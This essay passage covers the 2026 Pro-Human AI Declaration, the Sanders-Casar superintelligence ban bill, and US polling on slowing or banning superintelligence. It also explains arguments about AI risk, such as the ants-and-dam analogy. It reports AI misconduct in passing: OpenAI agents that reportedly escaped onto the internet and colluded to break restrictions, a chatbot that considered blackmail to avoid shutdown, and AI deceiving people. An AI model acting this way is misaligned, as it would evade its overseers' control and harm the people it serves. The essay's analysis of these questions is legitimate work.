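In 2026 FLI moved from a single demand to a programme. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that members of a new coalition wrote a declaration at several workshops, then met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January to ratify it. FLI published the declaration on 4 March. Hardin was FLI's press contact, and the account does not list attendees, votes or rejected clauses, so it is hard to tell how much the groups argued or how much of the text FLI had prepared beforehand.

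The organisations that endorsed the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed as individuals, as did Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 people, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and 313 organisations.

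These groups disagree about taxes, abortion and most other things in American politics. The preamble describes something they can all oppose, a "race to replace" people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and in decision-making. An actor can read this as a warning about digital copies of her face, a pastor as a warning about lonely parishioners who confide in chatbots, and a teacher as a warning about her job.

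The coalition also asked for less than full agreement. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) "agree with the spirit" of its principles. Dan Weld had signed the Asilomar Principles on much the same basis. Few people would have signed on stricter terms, given that there were 33 principles and such different supporters. However, a politician who opposes one clause can point to that phrase.

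The principles have five themes:

- Keeping humans in charge (7 principles). People must be able to understand, override and shut down AI systems. Superintelligence should stay prohibited under the two conditions from 2025.
- Avoiding concentration of power (6). The coalition rejects AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies, and wants democratic support for major changes to work and society.
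- Protecting the human experience (7). AI should not take the place of family, friends or faith communities. Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment, and must test chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them.
- Human agency and liberty (6). These cover privacy, free speech and religious practice, and forbid legal personhood for AI.
- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies (7). Developers bear legal liability for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties in some cases, such as when their systems cause catastrophic harm.

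That makes 33 principles, the number FLI gives. Dawn reported 34, but neither the website nor the printable version has a thirty-fourth.

The companion chatbot that gradually drew a woman away from her friends would conflict with the third theme. Two of its principles are that AI should not cause compulsive use by forming attachments and should not replace friendship. The coalition takes a position on a question that the Asilomar guests never raised, and that position does not depend on whether the woman is happy with her chatbot.

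The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wanted more attention to work. Its Tech Institute supported the spirit of the principles and the five themes but published a supplementary statement calling work "an essential element of human dignity". The institute asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI in the workplace, copyright protection, training designed around workers, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. It also rejected the idea that people must adopt AI.

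The supplement fills a gap in the 33 principles, none of which is mainly about jobs, even though job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey of Americans. Work appears in the preamble and in the principle on democratic support. A likely reason for the gap is that business-friendly conservatives and unions can both oppose replacing humans, but would struggle to agree on collective bargaining. The supplement let the unions ask for collective bargaining without requiring the others to sign.

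According to Dawn, FLI's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House describe its work as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China win. This is a reasonable objection to the clauses on superintelligence and self-improving systems, which would hold back American developers if other countries ignored them. It has little force against most of the other clauses, because measures such as labelling fake videos or keeping chatbots from manipulating children are very unlikely to decide the race with China.

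### What changed after Asilomar

| Subject | Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | Almost the same sentence, after a firmer one: humanity must remain in control |
| Shared prosperity | People should share AI's economic gains broadly, for the benefit of all humanity | The same, without the words about all humanity |
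| Failures | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm | They should also be able to find out who is responsible |
| Personal data | People should have access to their data and control over it | They should also be able to delete it from training data |
| Liberty | Uses of personal data must not unreasonably limit it | AI must not limit it, or freedom of speech, religious practice or association |
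| Responsibility | Designers share moral responsibility | Developers bear legal liability, and some executives should face criminal penalties |
| Self-improving systems | Strict controls must apply | Developers must not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously |
| Superintelligence | People should develop it only for shared ideals and all of humanity | A prohibition should apply until scientists agree and the public consents |
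| Weapons | Everyone should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | AI must not be able to control weapons of mass destruction |
| Alignment with human values | Designers should be able to assure it | No equivalent |
| How researchers work | Five principles on goals, funding, policy links, trust and safety races | No equivalent |
| Children, family and addiction | No equivalent | Several principles |
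| Legal personhood for AI | No equivalent | Forbidden |

Under the 2017 superintelligence clause, a company could decide for itself that it was serving humanity. The 2026 clause takes that decision away from the builders but does not give it to anyone in particular.

The declaration also uses firmer language than the Asilomar principles. The word "must" appears in 15 of its 33 principles, compared with three of the 23 from Asilomar. Violations of some of the new principles would also be much easier to identify. Joshua Greene had complained that he could not tell what it would mean to violate the principle on human control. The declaration keeps that sentence but follows it with an off-switch principle, and an inspector could check whether a system stops when its operator tells it to.

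The declaration does not mention alignment. The Asilomar guests had left open which human values a machine should match, and the members of the New Orleans coalition were unlikely to agree on an answer, given their differences. Control is simpler to demand, because a conservative Christian and a progressive can both want an off-switch without agreeing on what the machine should do. But people can then disagree about who should have that control. A government that could override every AI system in the country would have perfect human control and could use it against its citizens. This is presumably one reason the coalition added the theme on concentration of power.

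The declaration also does not use the word "extinction", though the Asilomar Principles mention existential risk and the 2023 statement was solely about it. The closest phrase in the declaration is "catastrophic harm". FLI still worries about extinction, as its 2025 statement made clear, but leaving it out probably made the declaration easier to sign for people mainly concerned about their children or their jobs.

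As a reply to the critics of 2023, the declaration does well on some present harms, with several clauses about chatbots that people already use. Bias and discrimination are again missing, except in the AFL-CIO's supplement, where the unions warn of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

None of the four texts has legal force. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill that would put some of the same demands into law. Sanders had already used the pause letter to argue for an earlier bill, which would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

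*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their new bill, proposes to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would review companies' plans before development and approve systems before public release. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

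The sponsors gave their reasons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They cited an incident in July 2026, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards, and argued that none had done enough to back up that promise. FLI had made the same complaint in 2023, but the sponsors could now support it with an incident.

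Some people in the industry agreed. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill.

The bill is stricter than FLI's 2025 statement because only another act of Congress, not a scientific consensus, could lift the ban. In a sense, Congress would be the judge of public buy-in that FLI's statement lacks, although it would represent only Americans.

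The bill also covers more systems than FLI's statement, which is about AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the sponsors' summary, a system counts if it can match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. An AI that equalled a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant but could not plan an event might count as superintelligent under the bill and still fall far short of FLI's definition.

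The clauses on "precursor" traits go even further. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the leading laboratories would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect.

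The sponsors present the pause on advanced AI as temporary and the ban as permanent. Which one applies to existing models therefore matters a great deal, even if, as a supporter could argue, the bill is meant to stop those laboratories. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Reason also notes that people could commit a crime through recklessness, without intending to break the law. This makes unclear definitions more troubling, because an engineer who misjudges them could go to prison.

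Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter, opposed the bill the day its sponsors announced it. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and had asked the Senate in 2023 for an AI agency. But he thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought the sponsors underestimated how hard it is to measure whether a machine matches human abilities, and gave hypothetical risks too much attention relative to current ones. He preferred Aguirre's wording because it gives companies a standard they can try to meet.

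The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one. Casar defended making the pause compulsory by arguing that no other industry is allowed to set its own tolerance for risk. President Trump, who had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, described the technology as a race that America was winning.

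The alliance from New Orleans has had some effect on politics in Washington. Sanders and Bannon both attended a conference on AI legislation in September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they had also found common ground in opposing data centres. But this shared opposition does not commit them to the same law, and the Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

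In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and said the bill might attract Republican votes. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

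## Does the public want superintelligence, and how much depends on the wording?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want binding safety rules, and independent pollsters find this as reliably as campaigners do. It is much less clear whether they want to ban superintelligence. Support for stopping it ranges from 21 to 82 per cent, mainly because some pollsters let people choose strict rules instead and others don't. Two of the best-known polls come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns for a ban.

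### Who makes up the 64 per cent?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its first poll in October 2025, in the same week as its statement on superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel. According to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

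Transformer reports that 30 per cent chose "never" and 34 per cent chose waiting until someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. The 34 per cent hold roughly the position in FLI's statement. The 30 per cent go further, since no scientific consensus would satisfy them. Another 16 per cent had ambiguous views, and 16 per cent would let companies go ahead, either through normal business processes or, for 5 per cent of respondents, "as quickly as possible".

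In Hardin's announcement of the statement, Tegmark inverted that last figure, saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This counts as opponents both the people who were unsure and the 11 per cent or so who would leave superhuman AI to normal business. Some of the latter may be happy with the race, since companies are racing each other in the normal course of business. It would have been fairer to say that opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one.

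Few people could answer a question about superhuman AI without an explanation, so the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied one, printed in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It defines superhuman AI much as FLI's statement defines superintelligence, and its examples include systems that improve themselves and "outmaneuver human organizations". It adds that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. When respondents rated reasons on both sides, 67 per cent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. This is reasonably balanced, but if people rated the reasons first, as the order of the findings suggests, they gave their overall opinion just after thinking about extinction, which most of them seldom do.

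FLI also found more opposition among people who scored higher on its 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI or wanted to wait, compared with 49 per cent of the low scorers. However, people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Both are true, but people who worry about AI are more likely to have heard of them, so the score partly measures worry. People's ratings of their own knowledge showed the opposite pattern. Among those willing to let development go ahead, 36 per cent called their knowledge advanced or expert, and 42 per cent used AI every day.

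Other results from this poll are harder to use because FLI asked about each approach separately, so people could support several that conflict. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so at least 4 per cent must have supported both.

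### Taking the 80 per cent apart

The Future of Life Institute ran its second poll, of 1,004 likely voters, in February 2026, two weeks before it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its report, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), found that 80 per cent preferred the overall vision of AI in Statement A and 10 per cent preferred Statement B.

| Statement A (80%) | Statement B (10%) |
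|---|---|
| AI serves people and does not replace them | AI progress moves fast |
| Humans stay in charge | Developers avoid heavy rules |
| Society prevents concentration of power | Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing |
| Children and relationships have protection | Markets decide what works |
| Privacy rights are strong | |
| Companies answer for the harm they cause | |

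Statement A combines protections that sound good but doesn't mention possible downsides, such as delayed cures, more expensive products or a Chinese lead in AI. Statement B names a method that many people distrust and hardly mentions what they would gain from it.

A bundle can also be more popular than anything in it. Suppose half the voters want strict privacy rules but would leave children's chatbots to parents, and the other half want the reverse. Everybody might still prefer Statement A to Statement B, even though only half the voters support each of those two protections.

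FLI also tested several of the protections in separate pairs, and they did only slightly worse than the package. Human control won by 77 per cent to 11, protection for children and relationships by 73 to 15, company liability by 72 to 15, and preventing monopolies by 69 to 16. So Statement A probably didn't contain a deeply unpopular clause. But these pairs were lopsided too. On monopolies, people had to choose either to prevent them and share the benefits broadly or to accept concentration as natural. Neither option suited a voter who would break up a monopoly but not force it to share its profits.

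Pollsters who were not campaigning on AI found similar results when they asked people to choose between care and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 per cent wanted them to move fast. FLI's sponsorship therefore does not explain its 80 per cent figure. The Fox result is the most impressive of the three because the question included the best-known argument for moving quickly. Still, it is easy to favour being "careful", and respondents who chose that option did not say which products should wait or for how long.

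### How easily do people agree?

FLI reported that 69 per cent of people in the February poll agreed with the declaration's principle that superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it, while 9 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent did neither. The poll used an agree-disagree question, which gives people one statement and asks how far they agree with it.

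Questions of this kind encourage agreement. Some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, out of politeness or to finish the survey quickly. The format also leaves out alternatives, so someone who would prefer licensing to prohibition may agree with prohibition because it is the only policy offered. And this statement includes reassurances that make disagreeing feel like opposing safety.

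Researchers can measure the habit of agreeing by asking people about both a statement and its opposite. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that included such a pair. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people gave an average of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 to the same sentence with "oppose". If their answers had been consistent, the second average would have been 8 − 4.90 = 3.10. The extra 0.30 suggests that the habit of agreeing raised each average by about 0.15. Without it, average support would be 4.75, still clearly above the neutral point of 4.

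So politeness explains only a little of the agreement, at least on slowing AI down. The same survey's item on banning AI "smarter than humans" averaged 4.66 on a 7-point scale, but it had no opposite version to compare with. Opinions varied a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so many people must have disagreed with the item.

### Changing the words

The best way to test wording is to give different people different versions of a question at the same time. YouGov did this in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter. Among respondents who read only the question, 58 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 61 per cent among those who first read that technology leaders had called for a pause, and 60 per cent among those who also read a short statement of the opposing view, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

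Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question that month and weighted the answers of 2,444 people to represent American adults. It tried to word the question more neutrally. YouGov had told some people that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter, while Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and explained why other leaders disagreed. Support was lower, at 51 per cent, with 25 per cent opposed and 20 per cent neutral. Rethink Priorities thinks its wording may explain the lower figure, though it also recruited its sample differently.

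The name used for the technology may not matter much. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* describes an experiment in which researchers asked people whether "AI", "robots" or both needed careful management. The choice of term made no difference to the answers.

Answers to questions about whether AI is good or bad vary far more between polls. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 per cent expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48 per cent expecting more good and 31 per cent more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also let people say they leaned slightly one way, and 19 per cent of its respondents were neutral, compared with 46 per cent of Monmouth's who expected equal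 amounts of good and harm.

Even nearly identical questions can get different answers. Monmouth found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 41 per cent opposed. Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent opposed. News about ChatGPT or differences between the samples could explain the gap. Anyone who relied on one poll's margin of error would be far too confident in its result.

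### Changing the alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes one option as a temporary ban on all systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

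That is a fall of 42 points in a single survey, caused by changing the alternative to a ban. A parallel test on local data centres used the same wording for the ban in both versions. Fifty-seven per cent would ban a data centre if its AI systems had no special rules, and 38 per cent if they had to meet safety requirements. Many people seem to vote for a ban because they object to having no rules.

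Someone who wants a prohibition could object that comparing it with standards was unfair, because the institute told people that the standards would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons and from evading human control. If developers could be relied on to meet such standards, there would be little need for a ban. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone knows how to control a much more intelligent system, so in their view the question offered voters a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The result shows that people would rather have safe AI than no new AI, but not what they would want if they thought the standards would fail.

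The institute also asked whether people agreed or disagreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Eighty-two per cent agreed and 8 per cent disagreed. The proposed ban differs in that it would start at today's level of ability. But most of the people who chose standards over the ban must also have agreed with this statement, so a campaigner could give very different impressions of public opinion by accurately quoting one result or the other.

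An older poll question also gave people no way to say they would accept superintelligence once it is safe, because its only statement was about prevention. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63 per cent agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent disagreed and 21 per cent were unsure. In FLI's 2025 poll, only 30 per cent chose "never". Some opinions may have changed between the two polls, but the 63 per cent is also very close to FLI's 30 and 34 per cent added together.

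### What do people think "AI" means?

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article in a public-opinion newsletter, compares two polls from 2025 that seem to conflict. Ipsos asked Americans whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 42 per cent said yes and 41 per cent no. Pew found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

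The Pew Research Center (2026) and Ipsos results conflict less than they seem to. Second Raven's comparison omits the 38 per cent in Pew's tables who were equally concerned and excited. People with mixed feelings could answer the Ipsos question either way. If a group equal to 32 of those 38 percentage points said yes, adding the 10 per cent who were mainly excited would give the 42 per cent that Ipsos found.

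Second Raven then put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT, but others thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical equipment or something futuristic. Whether they had considered society as well as individuals made a bigger difference. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62 per cent said the benefits were greater and 10 per cent disagreed. Among the 36 per cent who also mentioned effects on society, such as on jobs or privacy, 31 per cent said the benefits were greater and 39 per cent disagreed.

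Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The interviews can't establish that, because they took place after people had answered. Someone who dislikes AI will naturally mention jobs and surveillance when asked to explain why. The answer options may also have affected the results. Only 20 per cent of Second Raven's sample disagreed with a statement that 41 per cent had rejected when Ipsos used it, perhaps because more of Second Raven's respondents chose a middle answer.

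FLI avoided much of this confusion by defining superhuman AI before asking about it, but this made the answers depend on its definition. Respondents might have been more favourable to superhuman AI if the description had begun with cancer research and left out AI outmanoeuvring human organisations.

### Independent polls

Few independent pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly, but several have asked how fast AI should develop. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent were happy with the pace, 2 per cent found it too slow and 16 per cent were unsure. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports similar results from a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press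 and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with 64 per cent saying too fast and 8 per cent too slow. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought development was too fast.

The question format hardly matters here. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a March 2026 Ipsos poll that used an agree-disagree question, and 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

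The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, is the most useful independent poll on stopping AI. It gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. So more than three quarters wanted development slowed or stopped, and most of those people chose slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

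Support for rules was higher still, with 86 per cent saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9 per cent opposed. This question mentions a drawback, which most of FLI's do not, though people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see a slower pace as one. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked more simply whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, "or not", 74 per cent said no in March 2026, up from 69 per cent in April 2025.

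Quinnipiac also found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about extinction without expecting it. As Rethink Priorities pointed out about an earlier YouGov question, "concerned" could describe how likely people think extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. When Rethink Priorities asked about likelihood in 2023, only 9 per cent thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Some of the difference will reflect three years of news, but much of it probably comes from asking about concern rather than likelihood.

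There is much less evidence from outside the United States. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research mainly from North America and Europe and found general support for careful management and regulation of AI, including international rules. It also found that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons, and warned against applying Western results elsewhere. But general optimism about AI is a poor guide to opinions on superintelligence, because someone in India could like chatbots and still oppose a machine that can outwit governments.

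### The poll on the Sanders-Casar bill

Soon after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported the proposal and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and 63 per cent among Republicans. The article names no outside sponsor and only paraphrases the question.

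The paraphrase combines the bill's temporary pause with its permanent ban, so a voter who wanted only the pause had to support both or neither. The ban is the more extreme part, and only 30 per cent had chosen "never" in FLI's poll a year earlier. Opposition may have grown after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But some voters may also have accepted the ban to get the pause, and we can't tell without a separate question on each.

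### Which findings survive?

Set side by side, the questions on stopping AI fall into two groups.

| Who asked | Proposal | What people could choose instead | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Build nothing smarter than humans until companies can control it | Disagree | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Disagree | 69% |
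| Data for Progress, 2026 | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence permanently | Oppose | 68% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban anything more powerful than today's AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Wait for proof of safety, or go ahead | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |
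| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban anything more powerful than today's AI until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The proposals differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but every version without a middle option got more than 60 per cent support, compared with 30 per cent or less for every version with one. A headline saying that most Americans want to ban superintelligence would be accurate only if it added "until it is safe". Even then, most of the evidence comes from groups that want limits on AI.

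The evidence that people want slower development and compulsory safety rules is much stronger. This preference appears in forced choices, agree-disagree questions and questions with a middle option, among both Democrats and Republicans, and in polls by Pew, AP-NORC, Fox News and Quinnipiac. The size of the majority still varies with the wording. When the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

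### Could a poll establish public buy-in?

Polls can already show that the "strong public buy-in" required by FLI's 2025 statement is missing in America, though it would be much harder to show that buy-in existed. When people had to choose, no more than about a quarter preferred fast development or light regulation, however pollsters described the options.

On FLI's own figures, support would reach 50 per cent if scientists agreed that they could build superhuman AI safely and all 34 per cent who wanted to wait for proof accepted this, joining the 16 per cent already willing to go ahead. If everybody with ambiguous views joined them, support would reach 66 per cent, and 30 per cent would still say never. The statement sets no threshold, so a company could call either figure strong support while a campaigner called it weak. Actual support would probably be lower, because one in five respondents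 trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

Approving of something in a poll is also very different from consenting to it. A woman who tells a pollster that she approves of heart surgery has not agreed to an operation. To consent, she would need to know what the surgeon plans to do, what could go wrong and that she is free to refuse. FLI's respondents could not know who would build superintelligence, who would own it or what goals it would have. Many had probably never thought about it. Rethink Priorities worries that questions like these produce pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot and might not give again next week. Pollsters could reduce this problem by letting people hear from experts first, as a jury does, and could also ask the same people again a year later.

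The result may also depend on who writes the question. In FLI's 2025 poll, 58 per cent said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59 per cent said the same of competing with other countries. An AI company could write a question around those two reasons and might well get a majority for going ahead. As a safeguard, companies and campaigners could each write a version, an independent pollster could reject any that misled people, and only the lowest result would count. If 70 per cent said yes to the company's wording and 45 per cent to the campaigners', buy-in would be 45 per cent.

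It remains unclear whose consent should count. If people in China and India are as optimistic as Dreksler and colleagues suggest, a worldwide poll might show much more support for superintelligence than an American one. It could then find a global majority for building it while most Americans, who would also have to live with the consequences, were still opposed.

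## How have these ideas been explained to non-specialists?

Pollsters had to explain superintelligence before they could ask people about it. Researchers and campaigners had already spent years trying to explain it, using lists of myths, a comparison to ants, short stories, a film, a scenario with specific dates and the blunt claim that everyone will die. Each makes part of a long argument easy to follow but leaves other parts out. Stories and videos have reached by far the most people, and several have reached millions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has produced or paid for many of them, but its 2026 television advertisements are about family and work rather than superintelligence.

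### Correcting myths

Press coverage made early explanations harder. In 2015 Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the Puerto Rico open letter "remarkably even-handed" but criticized how CNET and BBC News had reported it. The Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* tries to correct such coverage. It describes a typical article, in which Stephen Hawking warns about the rise of robots beside a picture of a robot with a weapon, and identifies three misconceptions.

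- Consciousness. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything.
- Evil. "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." A superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, so the danger lies in goals that differ from ours.
- Robots. A superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because it could pay or trick people into doing physical work for it.

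FLI also answers readers who think machines can't have goals. It gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which behaves as if it wants to hit its target. The missile has no desires, but that doesn't make it any less dangerous to the person it is chasing.

The page explains that the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or malicious. But it says little about people using obedient machines to do harm. In Anthropic's survey, this worried Americans more than AI "going rogue".

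Some of the beliefs FLI lists as myths are also more clearly false than others. The point about the driverless car is hard to dispute. FLI also lists the belief that machines can't control humans, and replies that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. The comparison makes machine control conceivable, which is enough to rebut "can't", but a reader might think experts had settled how likely it is.

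The section on timelines is outdated. FLI reports that AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference gave a median date of 2045 for human-level AI, and that most people worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away. Several prominent people who share that worry now expect it within a few years, so anyone who relied on the page today would form a new misconception.

### Ants in the way of a dam

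To explain how competence could be dangerous without malice, Tegmark and FLI compare people to ants. Humans don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill on the site, "too bad for the ants". The comparison carries an argument with three steps:

1. A much more intelligent agent can do things that a less intelligent one cannot prevent.
2. In pursuing its goals, it will change surroundings that the weaker one needs.
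3. Unless its goals include the weaker one's welfare, it has no reason to hold back.

The comparison could fail at each step. Unlike ants, which had no part in making humans, people choose how to train an AI system and can test it before they let it build anything. FLI would accept this, since it uses the ants to argue for that work. A dam also floods only one anthill, and ants as a whole are doing very well. To cause human extinction in the same way, an AI system would need a project that covered most of the planet, or a reason to treat people everywhere as an obstacle. That could happen without hatred, as the dodo's extinction did, but the ant comparison alone doesn't show that it would.

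*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* objects that different species, and different human groups, have often reached arrangements that were not catastrophic despite their conflicting goals. Unlike ants, which have nothing to offer a dam builder, people could offer a machine a good deal, such as keeping the power stations running, and this might protect them for a while. That protection would weaken once robots could run the power stations. Peace between human groups also often depends on each being able to hurt the other.

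A more common complaint is that such warnings attribute human motives to machines. According to *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025), self-preservation, ambition and dominance arose because they helped living things survive and reproduce. AI systems are products of engineering and have never gone through that struggle, so people who fear their ambition may be mistaking competence for desire.

This is a good objection to stories about machines that crave power. It has less force against the ant analogy, because the dam builder has no wish to dominate the ants. It also doesn't answer Omohundro's argument about the off-switch, which doesn't depend on instincts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a reply to an earlier critic, agrees that there is no reason to expect superintelligence to "think" like people, but argues that this calls for more research because it makes the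 system harder to predict. The institute even thought it "quite probable" that such a system would not try to destroy humanity.

The underlying disagreement is about whether trained systems will have lasting goals at all, and some evidence now favours those who worry that they will. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to keep itself running. The chatbot did not evolve, but it had learned from a vast amount of writing by people, who did. A machine might therefore pick up something like a human motive by imitation, a possibility that both the ant comparison and the objection to it leave out.

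### A takeover that looks like business

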